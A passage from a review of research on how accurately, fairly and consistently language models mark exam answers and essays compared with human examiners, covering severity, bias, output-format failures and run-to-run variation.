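| Plots from programming exercises | 1,400 plots | 0.84 to 0.91 |

On school and textbook questions, the best model was almost as accurate as a human marker. When given the solution, Claude was off by an average of 6.5% of the available marks, while individual human markers differed from their majority verdict by 5.1%. On the plots, Gemini's average error was 4.2 marks out of 70, while pairs of human markers differed by 2.4 to 5.2 marks.

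The machine's essay result was poor, but the human markers did no better. Five people marked every script, and the rank correlation between any two of them averaged 0.05. With human marks this unreliable, even a marker that always gave the true score would correlate at only about 0.4 with the five-person average, so a decent machine could easily have looked useless. The Cambridge exam essays, where GPT-5.4's correlation was 0.67, are better evidence of how well models can mark essays.

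The physics essays also show that a low average error can be misleading. When Yeadon and colleagues added five marked scripts to the prompt as examples, the average error of the models' combined mark fell from 13.4 marks to 3.2, while two human markers differed by 6.8 on average. But the combined mark's rank correlation with the human average was only 0.03. The models had learned from the examples roughly what marks people give, but not which scripts should get higher marks. Judging by the spread of the human marks, a program that gave every script 66 would probably have had an average error of two to three marks.

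Yeadon and colleagues attribute the differences between tasks to how clearly each task defines a good answer. A marker can check a calculation against a correct answer, and a plot for labelled axes, units and a sensible scale. Essays have no such clear criteria, so the marker has to weigh content, argument and style.

The individual disagreements support this. Without a solution, all five models gave full marks to 13 answers that had a human reference mark of zero, typically plausible numbers in the right units. Supplying the solution cut these cases to two. But the number of answers that people had given full marks and every model gave zero rose from nine to 12. In one case, the models rejected 9.361 yards because the textbook answer was 9.4. A solution helps a model catch wrong numbers, but it can also make the model too rigid when several answers are acceptable.

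When the researchers gave the models false solutions, made by corrupting the correct answers (for example, by flipping a sign or multiplying by ten), average error rose to between 22% and 38% of the available marks. On five questions worth several marks each, all five models gave zero to a fully correct answer. A mistake in a mark scheme could therefore lose students marks on every script, whereas a human examiner might notice it.

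The contrast between tasks is probably a little weaker than the table suggests. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote all the answers to the structured questions because the researchers had no student answers. Students make different mistakes, and the researchers treat these results as an upper limit on likely performance in real use. The plots included both student work, averaging 64 marks out of 70, and AI-generated work, averaging 41. A gap that large makes the work easier to rank. The models also saw the code and text preceding each plot, which the human markers did not use.

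### Favourable results on other exams

Results from other subjects mostly fit the explanation based on clear targets. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) covers 1,200 answers to questions about computer commands. The models' marks agreed well with the consensus of human markers, with ICCs around 0.8, and agreement was highest on the most basic of four levels of question. A structured rubric improved agreement for every model and left GPT and Gemini with almost no overall bias towards harsh or lenient marking.

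That seems to contradict the psychology study, in which rubrics didn't help. The most likely reason is that the rubrics serve different purposes. Cambridge's condensed boundaries, for instance, describe First-class work as showing an "excellent range and command of material", which leaves the model to decide what counts as excellent. A rubric for a command can list the parts that a correct answer needs. If this explanation is right, a detailed rubric is worth the effort when it specifies what earns a mark rather than just describing quality at greater length. None of these studies tested this by giving the same model both kinds of rubric for the same answers.

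In *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026), GPT-5's marks had a concordance correlation of 0.81 with a human marker's. This statistic has the same formula as the covariance version of QWK, so 0.81 would pass the 0.70 threshold. Asking the model directly for a mark worked better than the researchers' own system, which split the marking into a series of steps. A weakness of the study is that it used only one human marker, so nobody can separate that marker's habits from the standard of the exam.

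Jauhiainen and Garagorry Guerra (2026), in *Evaluating Open-Ended High-Stakes Examinations with LLMs*, used GPT-4o to mark all 1,016 Finnish-language answers to one geography question from Finland's school-leaving exam in autumn 2023. The question asked students to describe three types of rainfall. For each type, the official scheme gave one point for the name, up to three for explaining how the rain forms, and one for a place where it occurs, for a maximum of 15 points. GPT-4o's mark was within two points of the official mark for 75% of answers and badly wrong for 3%.

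Coming within two points of the official mark for 75% of students is a good result for a model that was already old by the time of publication. About 60% of the official marks lay between 7 and 12, so a program that gave every student 10 points would have come within two points for somewhat fewer than 60% of them. GPT-4o clearly did better, but it still missed by more than two points for one student in four, on a single question.

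### Short answers and training on local marks

Short answers are not always easy for a machine to mark. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Michael Hardy, 2026; not the Hardy of the physics study) combined 890 results from eight studies. All eight used the same ten questions, five on science and five on reading, which American schoolchildren had answered in a few dozen words each. Each result was the QWK between human marks and those of one version of a model on one question.

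The models agreed less well with human marks on reading questions than on science questions. One reading question asked students to name a character trait of a girl called Rose and support it with a detail from the story. It was the easiest of the ten for human markers, who agreed with each other at a QWK of 0.97. The best of the trained systems reached 0.73 and GPT-4 only 0.50. Models often accepted answers such as "frustrated" or "helping", which describe a feeling or an action in one scene rather than a lasting trait. Hardy tried adding the full passage and more detailed instructions, with little effect.

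Across all ten questions, Hardy found no link between how closely human markers agreed and how well the models did. An exam board therefore can't assume that a model will mark a question well because human markers agree on it. But with only ten questions, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate link in either direction.

In Hardy's best-known result, decoder models did worse than encoder models by 0.37, which Hardy attributes to the decoders' training. Decoders, such as the GPT models, are trained to predict the next word. Encoders, such as Google's BERT, process a whole text at once and are well suited to sorting it into categories.

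There are several reasons to treat that number with caution. First, it is not really a difference in QWK. Hardy found a difference of 0.39 on a transformed QWK scale, which is stretched near 1, and converted the 0.39 back as if it were a QWK score. For an encoder with a QWK of 0.75, a difference of 0.39 on the transformed scale would put a decoder at about 0.52, a gap of 0.23.

More importantly, the comparison confounds a model's design with how researchers used it. According to Hardy's list of studies, all of the roughly 320 encoder results came from models fine-tuned on marked answers to these same questions, while about 490 of the 570 decoder results came from prompting alone. The regression is meant to adjust for this, but its data include few fine-tuned decoders and no prompted encoders.

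One study supplied 360 of the 890 results, with a median QWK of only 0.45. Hardy had already discarded its figures for one question because they seemed to come from mismatched data. When Hardy left out this study and another with suspect results, the estimated gap fell to between 0.14 and 0.28, and it was statistically significant in only one of nine versions of the analysis. Hardy advises trusting the direction of the effects but not their size. The newest model in the data is GPT-4.1 mini, so the analysis provides little evidence about the models that schools and universities could use at the end of 2026.

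The data support training on local marks more strongly than they support any particular model design. Median QWKs were between 0.69 and 0.76 in the four studies that only fine-tuned models, and 0.63 and 0.45 in the two that only prompted them. BERT, which is very small by current standards at about 110 million parameters, outperformed GPT-4 after training. The 2025 review describes a similar result in primary school mathematics, where a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 agreed with teachers better than the standard GPT-4 did. The model that Tonmoy and colleagues trained on examiners' marks is another example.

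This accuracy depends on having many marked answers to each question. Each of Hardy's ten questions had more than 1,000 for training, and a model trained on one question did not transfer well to others. An exam board could therefore train such a model for a new paper only after people had marked a thousand or so scripts.

Published results may also overstate how well language models agree with human markers. Hardy found 75 studies that tested language models on these ten questions, and 65 of them did not report QWK for all ten. Many used other measures or left questions out. Hardy suspects that researchers were hiding poor results. This is hard to prove, but the omitted questions tended to be those on which studies that reported their results more fully found low agreement.

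### Newer models

The models in the psychology study date from early 2026, and later ones might do better. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) tested some successors to those models, including ChatGPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models marked about 28 scripts from a university discrete mathematics exam with seven open-ended questions on topics such as proofs, probability and algorithms.

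The models marked too harshly under the first prompt, which required explicit evidence and complete justification. A second prompt, which allowed credit for valid ideas even if the notation or wording was imperfect, reduced the average error for every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error on the exam total fell from 12.7 marks to 8.0, the best result, and Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 16.3 to 11.1. The researchers wrote the second prompt after seeing the results of the first, apparently on the same exam, so some improvement was to be expected, and a fair test would use new scripts.

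The models were less successful at ranking students. The highest correlation with human totals was 0.58, for Gemini 3.1 Pro with the strict prompt, and the same model's correlation fell to 0.34 with the lenient prompt. With so few scripts, that drop could be chance, since the 95% intervals run from about 0.26 to 0.78 and from −0.04 to 0.63. Still, both figures are much lower than the physics results would lead one to expect for mathematics. One possible reason is that proofs allow many valid routes and a lot of partial credit, so the correct mark is less clear than for a one-mark calculation. Yeadon and colleagues likewise found larger errors on questions worth more marks. The exam is too small, and too different from the earlier ones, to show whether newer models mark better than older ones.

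### What agreement with human marks leaves open

All these studies treat the human mark as correct, but sometimes it isn't. One physics question asked for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. The answer being marked was about 4.2 million newtons, the force from the water alone. The textbook's answer was 28 million, because it included the pressure of the air above. The human reference mark followed the textbook and was zero. All five models gave full marks, which the statistics count as a machine error. The word "total" favours the textbook, but a physics teacher might reasonably want to give some credit or rewrite the question.

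If a mark scheme contains a mistake and both the examiner and the model follow it, they will agree on a wrong mark. Comparing more scripts would not reveal the mistake, but a blind review by experts might.

Good agreement on one exam doesn't guarantee good agreement on the next. The models' average error in the psychology study was 3.1 marks larger at Manchester Metropolitan than at Cambridge. Corsi and colleagues calculated that the mix of marks explained only 12% of this difference, even though marks were more spread out at Manchester Metropolitan and the models handled very weak and very strong work badly. Among assignments that human markers had given marks in the 60s, the average error was still 5.4 marks at Manchester Metropolitan and 2.4 at Cambridge. The assignments, the students' writing or the reliability of the human marks could each be responsible, but with only one human mark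 per assignment, the data can't separate their effects.

Results from one university can be a poor guide to choosing a model for another. GPT-5.4 had by far the highest QWK of the three models at Cambridge but the lowest at both of the other universities.

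## Experiments on bias and on what earns marks

Comparing a machine's marks with human marks measures how far they differ but rarely explains why. To find the causes, researchers either use a statistical model to split a marker's errors into parts or change one detail at a time and check whether the mark changes.

### Severity

Suppose an essay gets three marks out of six. The student may be weak, the task hard or the marker harsh. The many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool for studying human markers, separates these possibilities:

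ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = ability − difficulty − severity − stepₖ

Pₖ is the chance that the answer gets mark k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the chance that it gets one mark less. Ability belongs to the student, difficulty to the task and severity to the marker. The last term measures how hard it is to reach mark k on this scale. When the right-hand side is zero, the two marks are equally likely. The terms are in logits, the units of log odds, and each extra logit of severity divides the odds of the higher mark by about 2.7.

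Jiao, Song and Lee (2025), in *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, fitted this model to marks for writing by 30 American college students of Mandarin. Each student wrote two stories and two emails, using tasks from the AP Chinese exam. Two certified examiners and ten AI models, including ChatGPT 3.5 and DeepSeek R1, marked all 120 pieces from 0 to 6.

For overall marks, severity ranged from −0.81 logits for the second examiner to 1.25 for Gemini 2.0, with the first examiner at −0.20. Gemini 2.0 was therefore 1.45 logits more severe than the first examiner. If the first examiner is equally likely to give a piece of writing a three or a four, and Gemini 2.0 gives it one of those two marks, the chance that Gemini 2.0 gives the four is 19%.

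The other models were less extreme. Eight of the ten matched the first examiner's severity more closely than the second examiner did. This result is less impressive because the first examiner had supplied the marked examples and guidance the models used.

A model can be as severe as an examiner overall and still give different marks to individual answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro was almost exactly as severe as the first examiner, yet on one of the story tasks its QWK was 0.27 with the first examiner and 0.17 with the second. The study included only 30 students, so it is more useful for demonstrating the method than for choosing a model. The published version, *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring* (2026), warns against using the study to rank models.

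### The ENEM audit

A much larger study found bigger differences in severity. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, three times each. Students had submitted the essays to correction websites, whose markers used the official rubric. It has five criteria worth up to 200 points each, for a total of 1,000. These are half of the 12 models:

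| Model | Average difference from the human mark, in points | Correlation with human marks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

The most lenient and most severe models differed by 219 points on the same essays. Their scores correlated almost equally with human marks, but correlation does not measure severity.

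The quality of the human marks affects the measured differences between models and humans, but not the 219-point spread among the models, which all marked the same essays. Each essay had only one set of human marks, from an unidentified source. For a better human benchmark, Sunkavalli used four sets of essays from ASAP, the public collection with two trained markers per essay. The two humans' averages differed by about 1% of the mark range, while the models' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it. Eleven models will spread more widely than two people, but after allowing for that, severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much among the models as between the humans.

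Severity on this scale would make pass/fail decisions unreliable. With a pass mark of 600 points, essays that human markers passed but Nova Lite failed made up 56% of the whole set. Sunkavalli then estimated the model's average error from 100 human-marked essays and subtracted it. Wrongful fails dropped to 10% of essays, but wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%. This simple correction removed more than half of the wrong decisions, but about one essay in four was still wrongly passed or failed, at least by the websites' marks. Disagreement about which essays are better is harder to correct than severity, even if the model marks each essay several times.

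A correction also has to be redone when the model changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the same essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5 had. If a school switched versions between two year groups, its results would fall by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, even if the students wrote equally well. Amazon's update from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised marks by 125 points.

The audit also helps with a problem in the psychology study by Corsi and colleagues, where error in the human marks could have caused some of the apparent compression. On the ENEM essays, the models gave the weakest fifth 62 points more than the human markers did and the strongest fifth 216 points less, but human error could again account for some of the difference. The ASAP essays allowed a better test. Sunkavalli grouped them by the first human's mark and compared the models with the second human, whose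 errors had not affected the grouping. Compression remained clear in two of the four sets, disappeared in the third and reversed in the fourth, a set of long narratives. Compression is therefore real, but an exam board can't assume it will occur on a given task.

Small changes to the instructions can matter too. Rewording the English rubric considerably changed how the models ranked by severity, while rewording the Portuguese one barely changed the ranking. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect on a computer vision exam taken by 570 students. Their best set-up had an average error of 1.64 marks out of 35, while two human markers differed by an average of 2.61. Adding a short instruction to act as a strict grader raised the average error to at least eight marks for 14 of 17 open-weight models, and three of them stopped marking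 altogether.

### Halo effects and marking in batches

A halo effect occurs when a marker's impression of one quality of an answer influences the marks for other qualities. It is hard to measure because good writers tend to be good at several things. Sunkavalli used the Rasch model to predict each mark from the essay's overall quality, the criterion's difficulty and the marker's severity, then examined the differences between the actual and predicted marks. If a marker who is unexpectedly generous about an essay's grammar is also unexpectedly generous about its argument, these differences correlate.

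The first comparison suggested that the models had a bigger halo effect than people. Their leftovers on the ENEM essays correlated at 0.26 on average, compared with 0.15 for trained human markers. But the human figure came from English essays with different criteria. Sunkavalli then had the models mark the same English essays on the same criteria as the humans, and the result reversed:

| ASAP essay set | Models, median | Models, range | Two trained human markers |
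|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Sunkavalli regards the question as open, partly because the second check was not in the original plan. The human figures also changed a great deal with the method of calculation, so each of these numbers is useful mainly within its own comparison. Asking for each criterion's mark in a separate request roughly halved the halo effect, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16 across six cheap models.

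One student's answer may also affect the mark a model gives the next. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) gave six models 18 university physics questions, with three solutions to each question to mark in a single prompt. Five of the models gave marks only one to three points apart to solutions that human markers had placed ten points apart. The researchers suspected that the models judged the other two solutions against the first, and that they paid less attention to the middle of a long prompt. When the researchers submitted each solution separately in a later study, the gap was seven to ten points.

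The later study also used newer models, though, so it can't isolate the effect of batching. The choice of model seems to have mattered a lot, since o3-mini-high preserved 6.9 points of the gap when marking in batches, the same as ChatGPT-5.1 when marking solutions one at a time. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, a 2026 study of reports by software engineering students, also supports the concern about batching. It found that earlier marking in a session biased later marks, and it recommends a new session for each student, which takes little effort.

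### What earns marks in an essay

Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, looked for the features that separate machine marks from human ones. They tested six GPT and Llama models, the newest being GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Scout, on about 5,300 essays by American schoolchildren and university students learning English. On the school essays, the QWK between two human markers was 0.72, but no model reached 0.30 with a human marker.

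The researchers then read the essays on which the marks differed most. The models tended to mark short, undeveloped essays generously if they at least addressed the question, and to mark well-developed essays harshly for small spelling or punctuation mistakes, which the human markers seemed to overlook. In one set of school essays, every essay with the top human mark contained at least one mistake that a grammar checker could detect.

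This doesn't show that the models gave the extra marks for brevity. Human marks rose steeply with length, so the essays with low human marks were mostly short, and any model that compresses marks towards the middle would appear to favour short essays. Mathew and colleagues also sorted the essays by the same human marks they compared the models with, which exaggerates the compression. Testing for a preference for brevity would require essays that differ in length but are otherwise equally good.

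The finding about minor mistakes has better support. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested five open-weight models on nearly 40,000 essays. Some essays needed one overall mark (holistic marking), and others needed a separate mark for each of several qualities (analytic marking). On ELLIPSE, the collection of essays by English learners, the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, marked grammar 1.04 points lower than human markers did on a scale from 1 to 5, with a QWK of 0.20. It marked cohesion (how well the parts of an essay connect) 0.12 points lower, with a QWK of 0.57. By Uto's estimate for these essays, a QWK of 0.57 is about as good as a single human marker's.

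The prompts did not mention that the writers were learning English. Human markers who knew this may have made allowances, while the model may have applied the standard it would use for a native speaker. The bias was so consistent that five essays were usually enough to detect it.

Kucia and colleagues also tested whether a full rubric helps. It raised Llama 3.1 70B's QWK for overall marks from 0.53 to 0.60. But for the six separate marks on ELLIPSE, average QWK was lower with full descriptions (0.24) than with only the name of each quality (0.32). The researchers suggest that long descriptions impose too many competing demands at once. These rubrics mostly described levels of quality, so the study didn't test a checklist of points that earn marks.

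The holistic and analytic essays came from different students, which makes the two kinds of marking hard to compare. Sunkavalli avoided this problem by asking 11 models for one overall mark on ENEM essays that the same models had already marked by criterion. Some models became more severe and others more lenient, by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human marks. A severity correction calculated under one rubric may therefore be wrong under another, even for the same essays.

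### Changing a name, a race or a style

A direct test for bias is to give a model the same answer twice and change only a detail about the student. In an example from Hardy, ChatGPT gave a piece of writing by an eight- or nine-year-old one mark out of two when the prompt described the student as "White" and none when it said "Black". The comments also changed, from "several" spelling and grammar errors to "numerous" ones. The example shows what a teacher who asks only once might see, but it can't establish how often this happens, because a model may give different marks to the same answer by chance.

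A convincing experiment needs many answers and a measure of how much a model's replies vary by chance. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) uses such a measure to study written feedback. It changes the student's name and pronouns attached to an essay, or swaps gendered words within the essay, and compares any change in the feedback with the chance variation.

Experiments have found biases in AI marking, but many of the experiments are small or old. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of the risks of language models in education, describes an experiment by Warr in which ChatGPT 3.5 marked identical writing differently depending on the student's stated race, social class and type of school. The review calls the bias subtle.

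A filename alone may affect the mark. The pilot for *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) compared marks for identical texts whose filenames attributed them to a person or to a chatbot. Naming the chatbot lowered the mark by 0.24 points, with a standard error of 0.07. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the pilot used only four texts, all by the same writer.

The evidence from outside education is mixed. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a 750,000-prompt study of hiring and salary recommendations in which models favoured white female-sounding names. It also cites Vohra and Ravikiran's experiment on hiring, lending and medical triage, in which applications differed only by name. None of the 36 comparisons they chose in advance remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Asking the model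 to rank applications instead of rating them made about as much difference as the names did. This null result is a good reason not to generalise from Hardy's example, but it doesn't rule out bias in marking.

Larger effects appear when researchers change the style of an answer but keep its content. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a Llama model and a Qwen model marked 180 responses in mathematics, programming and essay writing. Llama marked essays 1.90 points out of 10 lower when they used informal language, and Qwen marked them 1.20 points lower. Essays with non-native phrasing also lost marks, and the effects of style changes on essays ranged from 0.64 to 4.25 standard deviations. In mathematics and programming, most changes had no statistically significant effect. Part of the essay penalty could be fair, since a rubric may reward formal style. But the penalty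 persisted when the prompt warned against bias, which suggests that such a warning is not a reliable safeguard.

Education Week reported in 2026 that models treat everything in a prompt as relevant, so they don't ignore a student's name the way a teacher can. Teachers don't always ignore names either. Chowdhury, Klauzner and Slonim (*What's in a Name?*, 2020) randomly assigned names to the coversheets of real exam scripts at an Australian university and paid people to mark them. The most economically significant discrimination occurred at grade thresholds.

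Leaving students' names out of the prompt doesn't hide everything about them. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics* (2025) reports that GPT-4o could often infer a student's gender from an essay alone. When it guessed, it was right between 86% and 96% of the time.

Marks can also differ between groups when the marker doesn't know which group each student belongs to. In 2024, researchers at ETS compared GPT-4o's marks with human marks on more than 13,000 essays. According to The Hechinger Report, neither the people nor the model knew the students' race. *Study finds anti-Asian racial bias in AI grading* (General, 2024) reports that students overall averaged 2.8 out of 6 from GPT-4o and 3.7 from people, while Asian American students averaged 3.2 from GPT-4o and 4.3 from people. GPT-4o therefore marked Asian American students 1.1 points lower than people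 did, compared with 0.9 points lower for students overall.

The extra 0.2 points may reflect how rarely GPT-4o gives top marks rather than anything specific to Asian American writing. FutureEd points out that GPT-4o gave only three essays the top mark, while people gave it to 732. Asian American students had the highest average, so a model that rarely gives top marks would lower their scores the most. The students would lose marks under either explanation, but telling the two apart would require comparing equally good essays by students from different groups.

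### Right marks for the wrong reasons

A model can give the right mark without judging what the rubric asks for, by relying on something that usually accompanies good work. This is called shortcut learning. In the potato question, a model might award the last mark to any answer containing the word "membrane". It would agree with examiners most of the time, since students who mention the membrane usually know what it does, but it would also give the mark to a student who wrote that water cannot pass through the membrane.

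Length is the most familiar suspected source of bias, but correlations can't show whether a model uses it. On the essays with one overall mark, Kucia and colleagues found that word count correlated at 0.71 with human marks and 0.47 with Llama 3.1 70B's. They conclude that length affected the model's marks less than people's. That may be true, but longer essays may really have been better, and random error in the model's marks would also weaken the correlation. On ELLIPSE, the correlation was higher for the model (0.33) than for people (0.18). The same uncertainty applies to the surface features that Corsi and colleagues linked to machine marks.

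Reading the model's explanation isn't enough to show what earned the mark either. Mathew and colleagues found that models praised the essays they marked highly and criticised those they marked low, but the comments and marks could both rest on the same shortcut. The models also differed in what they praised. On one school essay question, about 60% of GPT-4.1's praise concerned the student's ideas, while about half of Llama 2's concerned style.

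Shortcuts do the most damage when students have a reason to exploit them, and people can trick a machine marker into giving undeserved marks. High agreement on essays that students wrote for a human reader is weak evidence that agreement will stay high once students know a machine is marking.

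## Tests of output format and repeatability

Software has to extract the mark from the model's reply, so a student can get the wrong mark even when the model judges the answer correctly. Developers usually ask for replies in JSON, a notation that labels each piece of data so that a program can read it. For the potato question, a good reply might be `{"score": 3, "justification": "Omits partially"}`. A format violation is a reply that breaks the required format. The parse rate is the share of replies from which software can extract a mark.

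| Violation | Example for the four-mark potato question | What careless software might do |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid structure | `{"score": 3 "justification": "Names osmosis"}` (no comma) | Record zero |
| Missing mark | `{"justification": "Makes three of the points"}` | Record zero |
| Mark above the maximum | `{"score": 5}` | Reduce it to 4, which is full marks |
| Criterion marks that do not add up | `{"water": 1, "osmosis": 1, "direction": 1, "membrane": 0, "total": 4}` | Record the total of 4 |
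| Cut-off output | `{"justification": "The answer names osmosis and` | Record zero |
| Prose instead of a number | "Makes 2 points well and a third in part, so 3 marks" | Record 2, the first number it finds |

These errors are hard to spot later because the database contains an ordinary number, so a zero caused by a missing comma looks the same as a zero for a blank page.

*Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) measured how much repair rules matter in programs that score AI models, not students, on multiple-choice tests about images. The researchers kept each model's replies fixed and changed only the rule for replies that did not clearly name an option. On a test about faults in industrial parts, the official program matched these replies to the option with the most similar spelling. It converted the reply "The object is a nail" to "Yes", which happened to be correct.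 A model called Pixtral scored 66% under this rule, but 44% when the researchers counted unreadable replies as wrong.

Counting unreadable replies as wrong can make a model's score too low, because models sometimes give the right answer in an unexpected form. On a science test, the marking program accepted "The answer is B." but not "The answer is (B)." Accepting both raised one model's score from 45% to 74%.

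The program can also extract the wrong answer from a reply that follows the format. One model repeated the list of options while reasoning, before it gave its answer. It scored 78% when the program took the last option letter in the reply and 69% when it took the first. Similarly, if a marking model writes "this question is worth 4 marks" before awarding 3, the program could record 4.

Hasan and Lwowski tested five small models that run on a single consumer graphics card, and three of them never broke the format on the industrial test. Violations are rare in some larger systems too. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a model made 486,620 marking decisions about other models' answers and returned valid JSON at least 99.99% of the time. Sunkavalli's 12 essay markers had a parse rate of 100%. But output that parses can still contain impossible marks, such as 100 on a criterion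 marked in steps of 40. Sunkavalli's software moved such marks to the nearest permitted value and kept the originals.

### Twenty systems on handwritten answers

In September 2026, Tonmoy and colleagues published a study that tested format, accuracy and repeatability on the same exam answers. They used 485 scanned undergraduate answers, handwritten in response to 12 questions in nine subjects, mostly in computing. The rubrics had 47 criteria, each worth between half a mark and four marks, and the course examiner had given 1,982 criterion marks. The researchers trained models on 1,483 of these marks, used 208 to choose between versions of the models, and kept 291, from 72 answers, for the test.

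The study compared 20 configurations, made up of five systems each used in four ways. The systems were three vision-language models (Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Pixtral), a much smaller document-reading model called Donut, and a combination of the three larger models. The combination averaged Qwen's and InternVL3's marks and used Pixtral only when those two marks differed by more than one. Each system marked with a prompt alone, with marked examples in the prompt, and after two kinds of training. LoRA, the kind that worked better for the larger models, leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers that adjust its behaviour. The other kind retrains part of the model, or all of it in Donut's case.

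| System | Replies that broke the format, out of 291 | Parse rate after repair | QWK with the examiner | Average error, in marks | Same mark as the examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, prompt only | 155 | 100% | 0.60 | 0.66 | 29% |
| InternVL3, prompt only | 28 | 100% | 0.51 | 0.74 | 26% |
| Pixtral, prompt only | 0 | 100% | 0.48 | 0.72 | 32% |
| Qwen with LoRA | 0 | 100% | 0.73 | 0.44 | 61% |
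| Pixtral with LoRA | 0 | 100% | 0.66 | 0.51 | 56% |
| Donut, fully retrained | Not reported | about 52% | 0.30 | 0.76 | 33% |

Untrained Qwen broke the format in more than half of its replies. A recovery program removed stray formatting, handled cut-off endings and found a mark in every reply, so the parse rate was 100%. After repair, the model's marks agreed with the examiner's better than those of any other untrained system. Without repair, software that recorded invalid replies as zero would have lost most of these marks. The trained versions of Qwen needed no repairs.

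Format violations depend on the task as well as the model. Pixtral never broke the format in this study, but a compressed version of it failed to name an option in 29% of replies in Hasan and Lwowski's industrial test.

Donut gave no usable marks before training and produced marks for only about 52% of the criteria afterwards. Tonmoy and colleagues left replies without a usable mark out of the accuracy figures, which makes Donut look better than it was. It seems to have matched the examiner on 33% of criteria, more often than untrained Qwen, but the figure drops to about 17% if all 291 criteria count. The study reports the 52% alongside the accuracy figures, so readers can make this correction. Some of Donut's marks are also doubtful, because it was the only model for which the recovery program had to fall back on the first number in the reply.

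### The trained model and the human markers

The two lecturers who provided the human baseline marked the 291 test criteria independently, using the same questions, reference answers and rubrics. The QWKs between pairs of the three human markers were 0.50, 0.56 and 0.59, and each pair differed by an average of 0.69 to 0.75 marks. The two lecturers gave the same mark on only 20% of criteria.

Qwen with LoRA agreed with the examiner much more closely than either lecturer did, but it had trained on the examiner's marks, including marks for every question in the test. Before training, its QWK with the examiner was 0.60, not far above the lecturers' 0.50 and 0.56, so most of its advantage came from training. Training may have taught it to mark better as well as to imitate the examiner, but we can't distinguish the two by measuring agreement with that same examiner. A fairer test would let the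 lecturers study the examiner's marked scripts first, or also compare the model's marks with the lecturers' marks.

Trained Qwen's average mark was almost exactly the same as the examiner's, but about 6% of its marks were wrong by more than one mark. On a programming question, its average error was 1.6 marks per criterion, although this is based on only 20 criteria.

The researchers also mapped the parts of each page that the model seemed to rely on. Covering the highlighted parts did not change the marks significantly more than covering random parts, and four lecturers disagreed about whether the maps were useful. A reviewer therefore has little reason to trust a mark just because the map highlights a sensible part of the page.

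### Marks that change between runs

When Tonmoy and colleagues ran the three LoRA-trained models repeatedly, the marks for between 50% and 64% of criteria changed at least once, despite the high ICCs. These runs used a higher randomness setting than the accuracy tests, in which the models always chose their most likely output. Most changes were small, and the SD of a criterion's marks across runs averaged between 0.25 and 0.32. If the changes are independent, the total for a paper with 20 such criteria would have an SD of at least 1.1 to 1.4 marks, enough to move some students across a grade boundary. Qwen, the most accurate of the three models, had the lowest ICC.

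Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro (2026), in *Beyond Unit Tests*, found large differences between models in a university machine learning course. The students submitted notebooks, documents that combine code, graphs and written analysis. Four older OpenAI models marked the first homework of 23 students five times:

| Model | Students with the same total in all five runs | Largest change in one student's total, in points |
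|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 15 of 23 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 11 of 23 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5 | 3 of 23 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3 of 23 | 6.5 |

The researchers attribute the difference to temperature, the setting that controls randomness. GPT-4.1 allowed a temperature of 0, while the GPT-5 models required at least 1. Temperature probably explains part of the difference, but the models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate its effect. Even GPT-4.1 changed the totals of eight students.

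Marks can be consistent even at a temperature of 1. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) used that setting with three GPT models and Gemini 3 Flash. Agreement between repeated runs, corrected for chance, was between 0.89 and 0.97. The models in the psychology study by Corsi and colleagues also gave nearly identical marks when they re-marked the same assignments.

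Repeatability also depends on the task. When Yeadon and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3.2 five times at temperature 0, it gave 89% to 93% of the school and textbook physics answers the same mark every time. Raising the temperature to 0.4 or 0.8 made little difference, with 91% to 97% of marks staying the same.

Essay marks were much less stable. The model marked 60 scripts, each containing five essays, six times at temperature 0, and no script got the same total every time. The standard deviation of a script's total averaged about three marks out of 100, and some totals varied by as much as 15. Even among individual essay marks, only about 10% stayed the same across all six runs.

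Marks can be fairly stable without being right. DeepSeek's essay rankings correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 from one run to another, but their average correlation with the human ranking, which was itself unreliable, was no higher than 0.15. Averaging several runs of one model therefore has limited value, because it reduces only the variation between runs. In Sunkavalli's essay data, differences between runs accounted for 8% of the variation in marks, while differences in severity between models accounted for 17% and the models' disagreements about particular essays for another 14%.

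### Why runs differ

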